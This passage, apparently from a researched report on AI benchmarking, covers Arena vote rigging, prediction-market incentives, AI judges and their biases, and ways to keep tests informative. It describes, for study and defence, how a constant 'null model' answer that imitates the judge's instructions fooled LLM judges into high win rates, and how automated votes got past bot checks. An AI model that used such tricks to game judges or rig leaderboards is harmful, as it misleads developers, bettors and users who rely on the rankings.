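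They also suggest giving equal weight to different groups of prompts, so that a large number of questions in one language can't dominate. They tested a defense against extra models, using a version of the Bradley–Terry fit that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

As of January 2025, Arena had bot protection, limits on use and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA test. Outsiders can't easily tell what it does now. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which described its defences, is now marked as out of date, and Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 doesn't mention rigged votes. Arena may be keeping its methods secret so that attackers can't work around them, which would be sensible, but then the public can't judge how well they work.

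### Has it happened?

No one has publicly documented a case of false votes changing Arena's rankings. In January 2025 Arena stated that it knew of no attempts. The studies of vote rigging used copies of old data, so they don't show that an attack would get past Arena's current defences. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, though, because a careful attack would look like ordinary voting.

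The closest thing to a real attack is a small test by Zhao and colleagues. On 13 October 2024, they used a program that got past Cloudflare's bot protection and reCAPTCHA to send 100 prompts to the live site and submit votes. They voted only for ties, to avoid favouring any model. Automated voting was therefore possible at the time, but an attack would need far more than 100 votes, and Arena has had two years to improve its defences.

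### Betting on the leaderboard

Bettors as well as developers now have a reason to cheat, because some bets on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket depend on Arena's ranking. Hiner, in *Prediction markets*, reports that Kalshi opened a market in November 2024 on the best AI model as measured by Arena. Traders bet around $20 million on AI markets across several sites in the first half of August 2025, according to Raab (2025).

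Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a Polymarket contract that pays out according to which company has the top model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. If two companies' models are still tied after the other tie-breaks, the company that comes first alphabetically wins, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*. A trader could therefore profit from false votes that affect the ranking only until noon that day.

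Castle sells bot detection, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but signs of similar behaviour have appeared elsewhere. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart while Kalshi was taking bets on whether it would reach number one. Traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out. Nobody has publicly proved that a bettor was behind the streams.

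The evidence from financial markets is stronger. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract on Bitcoin's price over five minutes. After the contract launched, Bitcoin trading surged at settlement times, and the price then swung back. They conclude that manipulators profited at the expense of ordinary traders. This shows that traders will exploit such a contract when they can, but they may not be able to manipulate Arena's rankings, because casting thousands of convincing votes is much harder than buying Bitcoin.

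The sums bet on Arena rankings are fairly modest. Two platforms had drawn about $1.95 million in bets on November 2026's best model, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model*, and an attacker could win only part of that. For an attack to pay off, the race also has to be close between companies, not just between models. In late November, Google's models held both first and second place, so false votes that swapped them would have changed the leaderboard without changing which bets paid out.

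## Can AI judges stand in for human voters?

Collecting thousands of human votes on a new model takes days, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions. An AI judge, a language model or trained reward model that scores or compares answers in place of a person, can do this in under an hour. Ranking one model on Arena-Hard, the best-known test that uses an AI judge, costs about $20, or 2 cents per comparison.

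Developers can also repeat such a test with the same prompts and the same judge, which they can't do with Arena because its voters keep changing. But a judge can be consistently wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a chatbot that coaches people on dental hygiene, cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It also cites an early, more encouraging finding that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

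### How Arena-Hard works

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from questions that Arena's users had asked. The method has six steps:

1. Take 200,000 Arena prompts, remove duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations with more than one turn, and sort the rest into about 4,000 topics.
2. Have GPT-4-Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt has, such as specificity, complexity and a need for expert knowledge. Drop prompts with fewer than six, and topics that average fewer than five.
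3. Pick 250 of the remaining topics at random and take two prompts from each.
4. Have each model answer all 500 prompts, and pair every answer with one from an anchor, a fixed model that all the others have to face. The original anchor was an early version of GPT-4.
5. Ask the judge to write its own solution and then rate the two answers on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Repeat with the answers swapped, in case the judge favours whichever comes first.
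6. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the 1,000 verdicts per model, and rank the models by their estimated win rate against the anchor.

Selecting hard prompts makes the test better at telling models apart. In three pairs of models that Li and colleagues examined, the stronger model's lead tended to grow as the prompts scored higher in step 2. Arena-Hard gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 22.6% for the older MT-Bench.

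### What does a 98.6% correlation mean?

The 98.6% correlation with Arena that Singh and colleagues cited comes from the abstract of the Arena-Hard paper. The paper's main comparison with other benchmarks gives a lower figure, 93.2%. That comparison covers 20 leading models from April 2024 and uses Arena's English-only ranking. Kendall's τ for the same models was 0.80, so Arena-Hard and Arena ranked about 19 of the 190 possible pairs of models in opposite orders.

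A very high correlation can hide serious errors at the top, because most of it comes from pairs of models that are easy to order. If a benchmark ranked 20 models and got the bottom 15 exactly right but put the top five in reverse order, its rank correlation with the true order would be 97%, higher than Arena-Hard's 93.2%. It would still mislead anyone choosing among the top five.

Agreement has been much lower with more recent models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran 22 models on Arena-Hard's second version, which has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. With the open model DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average τ with Arena's human ranking was 0.48, so about one pair in four was in the wrong order. The models, the prompts and the judge had all changed since 2024, so the drop has no single obvious cause.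 The comparison also puts the judge at a slight disadvantage, because Arena's ranking includes the easy everyday prompts that Arena-Hard leaves out.

### The choice of anchor

Comparing every model with one anchor saves a lot of money. For 22 models and 750 prompts, it takes about 16,500 verdicts, compared with 173,250 for all 231 pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did both, using each of the 22 models as the anchor in turn. The table shows how well some of the single-anchor rankings agreed with the judge's all-pairs ranking and with Arena's human ranking, measured by τ.

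| Anchor | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the group but the worst anchor (the model that all the others are compared with). It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to rank the others. A very weak anchor is just as unhelpful because it loses to almost every model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend an anchor from the middle of the group.

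A better anchor solves only part of the problem, though. When DeepSeek-V3 compared all the pairs without an anchor, its ranking still had a τ of only 0.495 with the human ranking. For four other judges, τ was between 0.333 and 0.514. Most of the disagreement with voters must therefore come from something else, such as the judges' preferences or the different mix of prompts.

The choice of judge can also change a model's rank. On Arena-Hard's public leaderboard in May 2026, Gemini 2.5 came second with one judge, winning 79% of its comparisons, and eighth with another, winning 49%.

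Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are also too few to reliably separate closely matched models. A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. A tester needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 advantage. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts qualify on average, so the test would need about 1,370 in total. With o3 Mini, the most informative anchor, 61% qualify and the test would need about 1,010.

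### Length and layout

In its guidance for businesses, Google warns that AI judges can favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar or formatting, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed anchor, was severely biased towards longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

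Their correction resembles Arena's style control for human votes. It fits this formula to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that model m beats anchor b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

Here θ is a model's general strength, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the typical size of such differences. The weight φ measures how much length affects the model's results. The last term allows for some models doing better on harder prompts, where γ is the difficulty of prompt x. The tanh function levels off, so going from 2,000 to 3,000 words matters less than going from 200 to 1,200. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all the prompts with the length term set to zero.

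After the correction, the same brief and detailed answers scored between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. On the 20 models that Li and colleagues used, however, the corrected AlpacaEval's correlation was only 0.919, which shows how much these figures depend on the choice of models. Like style control, the correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail.

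AI judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models on pairs of answers written to differ in one respect. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, with a bias of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers, at −0.12. All five still chose a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

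In the same tests, formatting bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, compared with at most 0.04 for the order of the answers. The formatting bias was mostly towards answers with headings and lists over plain prose. Corrections helped some of the judges. The best setup used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, and reached 71.0% agreement at about a tenth of a cent per judgment. Chance alone would have given about 36%, judging by the accompanying κ of 0.549. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same corrections reached 69.5% and cost 15 times as much.

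### The model that always gave the same answer

AI judges can be tricked into favoring answers that have nothing to do with the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a "null model", a program that gave the same answer to every prompt. The answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions and replaced the real comparison with a fake one. The null model got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and 83.0% on Arena-Hard, higher than any real model on either leaderboard at the time.

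Those win rates are out of date, because the judge was a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and Arena-Hard has since changed both its prompts and its judges. Anyone who reads two of the null model's answers will also notice the trick. The experiment still warns against relying on correlation to validate a judge. Both benchmarks had agreed well with Arena on honest entries, but that agreement didn't show how the judge would score an answer written to exploit it.

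### Do judges prefer their own answers?

The main finding of *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 30 September 2026) is that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people choose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a 70% increase would mean that the model chooses them in 68% when it is the judge. The increase can't be the same for every model, because a model whose answers people choose 60% of the time would have to choose its own answers 102% of the time.

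Human votes are a sensible baseline for measuring whether an AI judge favors its own answers. A strong model's answers should win more than half of their comparisons, so a judge that chooses its own answers 60% of the time isn't necessarily biased. But voters miss errors, and a judge that catches those errors may be right to disagree with them. Arena sells evaluations based on human feedback, so it benefits from evidence that AI judges are a poor substitute for human voters.

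Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers instead of relying on voters. They found that much of the self-preference was deserved, because the judge's own answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted on questions the judge got wrong, plausibly because a judge that has made a mistake will tend to accept the same mistake in another answer. This suggests that Arena-Hard's instruction to solve the problem first should help on questions the judge can solve but may hurt on those it can't.

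Excluding a judge's own answers doesn't fully correct for its preference for them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that traced part of this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. A judge could therefore favour another model that writes similarly, perhaps because that model's developer trained it on the judge's output.

Another common remedy is to use several judges. The same paper cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different families can match human ratings better than one large judge. But voting doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges predicted human preferences less accurately than a single small model trained on those preferences.

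### Arena's AutoEvals

Arena also trains its own judges on human preferences. It launched AutoEvals on 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). They use a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Arena trained it on millions of votes to give higher scores to the answers that people had chosen. To rank a new model, Arena then follows these steps:

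1. Sample a real prompt from its human battles, along with the two answers.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompt, and use its answer in place of one of the two.
3. Score both answers with the reward model and turn the difference into a fractional vote. With the standard formula, scores of 2.0 and 1.5 would give the first answer 62% of a vote.
4. Add these votes to the human votes on other models and calculate Arena scores as usual.

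The reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't favour the one on the left. Arena reports that the model predicts human votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

To validate AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it only on models released later, so the reward model couldn't have learned their results in advance. The AutoEval ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most of its scores were within the live scores' confidence intervals.

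That correlation is open to the same objection as Arena-Hard's. The head-to-head tests covered more than 40 models, and a ranking of 40 could have its top eight in reverse order and still have a correlation of 0.984. The head-to-head results are more informative. AutoEval picked the right model more than 90% of the time when the gap was over 10 Arena points, and every time when it was over 15. Arena considers models within 5 points of each other indistinguishable even with live votes.

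This is much better than the results for general-purpose judges on Arena-Hard, but it isn't enough to rank the top models. In late November 2026, the models ranked fifth to tenth on the text leaderboard were within 6 points of each other, so 15 of the 45 pairs in the top ten were closer than the gaps for which Arena reports an accuracy. Enough human votes would separate such pairs, but extra votes from a reward model don't help once its errors are larger than the gap.

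### What a copy of voters' taste leaves out

A reward model that predicts votes perfectly would also reproduce voters' mistakes. If people tend to choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, a model trained on their choices will learn to do the same. Style control can remove the average effect of length and formatting from the model's votes, as it does from human votes, but it can't remove an error that nobody noticed. Arena's validation can't detect this problem because it tests the model against the same kind of votes.

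In 2024, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* described a test that measures agreement with human preferences separately from the ability to identify correct answers. It contains 16,038 pairs of answers with human preferences, and 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each that a computer could mark as right or wrong. A judge could do well on the first part and badly on the second. Comparable results for the AutoEval model would show how often it rewards wrong answers.

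Voters' tastes also change, and a reward model learns from old votes. Arena acknowledges this and says training has to combine the long historical record with recent feedback. Its test covered only models released within about three months of the end of the training data, which is too short to show how quickly the predictions go out of date.

A learned judge may also be easier to optimise against than the voters it copies. A developer can try thousands of answers on a reward model in the time it takes to get one human vote, and get a precise score for each. Arena suggests using AutoEvals to shortlist the best models from a large pool, which is a sensible way to save votes but also picks the highest of many scores. Suppose the reward model rates each of 50 equally good versions about 5 Arena points too high or too low. The version with the highest AutoEval score will be overrated by about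 11 points, and more AutoEval votes won't correct this. Human votes would, but they wouldn't correct a gain that comes from appealing to a taste the reward model shares with voters.

Arena's research shows that training on learned preferences can raise a model's rank with real voters. In October 2026 it reported training image generators with rewards based on 5 million Arena votes, combined with explicit quality criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The images may well have improved, and pleasing people is a large part of the goal of image generation. A similar gain on medical or legal questions would be harder to interpret.

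### Where AI judges are good enough

AI judges work well for finding large differences between models. A developer with 30 versions of a model can use one to discard the clearly weak ones, then collect human votes on the few that remain. Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal versions does little harm at that stage. If any of the versions are related to the judge, however, the developer should use a judge from another model family.

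AI judges also become more reliable when they can check an answer instead of relying on how it looks. In November 2026, Arena described using agents that operate a computer to test applications built by other models, so the judge can click a button and see whether it works. Using these judges to choose between several attempts raised a measure of performance from 55.4% to 75.5%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly recommends giving judges access to the documents an answer cites. It found that AI judges' preferences differed substantially from people's and sometimes depended on superficial features such as length or a citation's year.

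AI judges are a poor substitute for human voters when measuring what people want. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026), users submitted their own data and chose between two complete analyses by anonymous models. Three AI judges then compared 500 of the same pairs. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges more often chose analyses that had used more tools and produced more files, and their explanations emphasised validation and statistical support.

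Neither the users nor the AI judges are clearly right, since an unnecessary chart may impress a user and an unnecessary file may impress a judge. A company that wants its managers to read and use the reports should ask the managers which ones they prefer. If it mainly worries about faulty statistics, it might learn more from the AI judges, as long as someone checks whether the errors they report are real.

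## How can tests be kept informative?

Most fixes for an uninformative benchmark address contamination or saturation, but not both. New or secret questions reduce contamination, but a good enough model will still get them all right. Harder questions postpone saturation, but developers can train on them once they are public.

### New questions every month

*LiveBench* (2024) bases its questions on recent maths competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. It replaces about a sixth of them each month, according to Zhang and colleagues, so replacing the whole test takes roughly six months. Every question has an answer that a program can check, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge.

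*LiveCodeBench* (2024) takes problems from programming contests and records each one's publication date. A tester who knows when a model's training data ends can score the model only on later problems. The dates also help detect contamination, because a model that has memorised old problems should do worse on those published after a particular date. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems the contest site LeetCode published after August 2023. Harder contests could also cause a drop, but they would affect every model at the same time. *LiveCodeBench* also reports signs of overfitting to HumanEval, an older set of 164 short programming tasks.

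Fresh questions don't always separate the best models, though. In the study of 60 benchmarks, LiveBench's scores were bunched together. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, dropped LiveCodeBench from its main index in January 2026, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Refreshing a test also makes it harder to compare scores over time. Two LiveBench editions three months apart share about half their questions, and editions six months apart share almost none. Suppose one model scores 75% in January and another scores 78% in July. The second model might be better, or July's questions might be easier. The maintainers can check by running some old models on the new questions. If those models score 4 points lower in July than in January, the newer model's real lead is about 7 points, assuming the change in difficulty affects all models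 equally. But rerunning models costs money, and companies eventually withdraw their old ones.

### Questions that developers don't have

A test with private questions can keep the same ones for years, so scores from different years can be compared, but outsiders have to trust the people who run it. The questions also aren't completely secret, because anyone who tests a closed model sends them to its developer's servers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, runs open models on its private tasks only through providers that retain no data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

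FrontierMath shows what can go wrong. Epoch AI announced this set of unpublished problems in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding the same day. In January, a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

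Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. This isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's higher score, because the public version was a different model and used less computation, and Epoch AI tested it on 290 problems instead of OpenAI's 180. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its agreement not to train on the problems, but such an agreement still leaves a developer free to use them to choose between versions of a model.

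Epoch AI later used a better safeguard for FrontierMath's Tier 4, withholding 20 problems even from its funder, OpenAI. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained on those 28, the model should have done better on them. The comparison rules out a large gain from memorised answers, but it can't show whether seeing the 28 examples helped OpenAI prepare for similar problems.

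### Questions chosen because models fail them

Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench in 2020 to keep tests hard by having people write questions meant to fool a current model. For example, a volunteer would try to write a negative film review that the model misread as positive. If other people agreed that the review was negative, it went into the test. After developers trained better models, the organisers would start another round against one of those.

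Writing questions that a particular model fails makes the test unfair to that model. Suppose two equally good models each fail 20% of possible questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test that includes only questions the first model fails, the first will score 0% and the second 80%. Writing questions against several models, as Humanity's Last Exam did, reduces this bias. But the questions may still be ones that ordinary users would never ask.

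François Chollet designed the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles so that each would have a new rule and memorised knowledge would be of little use. It stayed hard for AI models for five years, until o3 scored well in December 2024. The second version came out in March 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles within two attempts, while o3 scored about 4%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, only 11 months after the release.

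Those lifetimes exaggerate how much faster progress has become, because few large labs worked on the first version before a prize competition drew attention to it in 2024. Even so, scores on a test that took years to plan came close to the maximum in under a year. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with a person. The leading models scored below 1% at launch.

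### Paid work as the test

Other benchmark builders use work that somebody has already paid for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 with 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human graders compare an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

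The best agent in the original study succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, that 20-point gap is nearly five times its standard error, so the test clearly separated the leading models, which few others did at the time.

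The result is also easier to interpret than an exam score, because a successful project is something a client would have paid for. But the projects leave out much of what freelancers do, since Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that required talking to the client. People also have to inspect every file, so developers can't run the test as cheaply or as often as a multiple-choice exam.

FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 programming tasks, avoids most of that human labour. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change to their software. Automatic tests and an AI judge make the decision, so the result depends partly on how well the judge's standards match a maintainer's. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 46%, and three other models have 42%, a gap of only about five tasks, or roughly one model's standard error. Realistic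 tasks take so much effort to build that tests made from them tend to be small, which limits their precision.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR built a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. Pay skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks, use an expert's estimate instead.
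2. Run the model on each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks.

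A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of about that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

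The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but the length of METR's longest tasks limits what it can measure. Understanding AI explains that to estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. If a model solves nearly everything, its horizon could be just beyond the longest tasks or far beyond them. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new tasks lowered the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

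The improvement lasted only weeks before METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to near-saturation and warns against taking the estimate literally. The top of the interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

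The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in these times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons hardly changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. METR thinks the model earned its high scores on the public tasks legitimately. If so, the drop mainly shows how much an estimate near the top of the range depends on a few tasks.

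Longer tasks are expensive to add. If three specialists each spend a 40-hour week on a task at $100 an hour, timing it costs $12,000, and more if some of them fail. A month-long task would cost about four times as much, and a new model may be able to do it by the time METR has finished timing it.

METR released a new version of its test in November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these restore some room for scores to rise, but they require human judgement, so the scores depend more on who does the judging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who carried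 out the update, say in their report's title that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

### Getting more from each question

METR's curve is a special case of item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The usual formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a question in place of one opponent and a discrimination value added for each question. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, whereas item response theory normally estimates it from the test results.

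Suppose two models have abilities of 1.0 and 1.5, and a tester can use either of two items. Both items have a discrimination of 1.5, but one has a difficulty of −2 and the other a difficulty of 1.

| Item | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Information about the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −2) | 98.9% | 99.5% | 0.02 |
| Hard (difficulty 1) | 50.0% | 67.9% | 0.56 |

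The last column is a²P(1 − P), which statisticians call the item's information. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it would be 0.13 with 100 hard items and 0.64 with 100 easy ones. The tester would need about 2,300 easy items to match the precision of 100 hard ones. A hard item with a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1.5 would give only a ninth as much information.

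These calculations let a tester choose a small set of useful questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) estimated models' accuracy on MMLU's 14,000 questions to within about 2 percentage points using 100 of them. The same calculations can also flag likely mistakes in the answer key. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones do, its discrimination is negative, and someone should check the answer.

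But this can't fix a saturated test, which has no informative items left to choose. The estimates also come from existing models, so they may be wrong for a new kind of model that fails on different questions.

### Joining many tests on one scale

The same method can connect tests even when few models have taken all of them. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the models are, which shows how much harder C is than A. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) connected 38 benchmarks and 179 models this way, using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

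The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this. It treats each benchmark as a single item and fits a version of the formula above to models' overall scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The benchmarks WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in discrimination, which Epoch AI calls slope.

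| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 175 | 91% | 99.8% |

The last two rows apply the same formula to stronger models. ARC-AGI better separates models whose ability is near its difficulty, but WeirdML stays useful for longer. The gap between models at 170 and 175 is still nearly 4 points on WeirdML, but less than half a point on ARC-AGI.

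The index can therefore follow progress over a much longer period than any single benchmark. But it still needs new tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a new model couldn't be placed on the scale if every test were saturated. Difficulty estimates for new tests are also poor at first. Ho and colleagues think their estimates are too high for the newest tests, on which nearly all models have low scores.

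The main assumption, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false, is that one number can describe a model's ability. In their own data, Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They cite Burnham, who found a second dimension in benchmark scores and called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths. A high overall score that comes from strong coding could mislead a buyer who needs software to read scanned forms.

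The assumption is even weaker when the scale includes people, because some tests are trivial for humans but hard for models and so have no single difficulty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This is more realistic but requires more data and no longer gives a single ranking.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions.

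Ho and colleagues checked their ability estimates against METR's time horizons and found a close fit (an R² of 0.85). Both measures rise over time, and any two steadily rising measures will correlate, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though it does show that the scale isn't wildly wrong.

The order of models on such scales is more reliable than the distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar scale to estimate how fast the price of AI services of a given quality was falling. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the order of the models (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, compared with an original estimate of 0.73.

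Claims about the speed of progress depend on those distances. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, and it wrongly found one 38% of the time. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration later that year. This makes a real change more likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

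### Does the test measure the right ability?

None of these methods guarantees that a test measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded how each one defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and analysed the scores. Only about half of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. One of the review's examples is a maths test built from an exam that bans calculators. Its writers will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

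Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores from tests of other abilities. For instance, the model rankings from two maths tests should be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a history test.

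*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking these last two with a statistical model of the correlations between benchmarks. More computation raises maths and history scores together, so it is hard to show that either test measures something specific. Item response theory with a single ability can't show this, because it assumes that no test measures anything specific.

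*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scoring guides and an automated rater to rate what each question demands, then works out how much of each demand a model can handle. A question's rating doesn't change when models improve, so these scales don't saturate. The ratings can also show that a supposed reasoning test mostly requires knowledge. However, someone still has to check the automated ratings, and the scales are of little use at levels where nobody has written any questions.

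### Retiring a test

Once a test is saturated, its maintainers can replace it. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, went through nine versions in 2026. The January version dropped MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), AIME 2025 (a maths competition) and LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* notes that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. The main changes since then are listed below.

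| Version | Released | Main tests removed or replaced | Weight of private or held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
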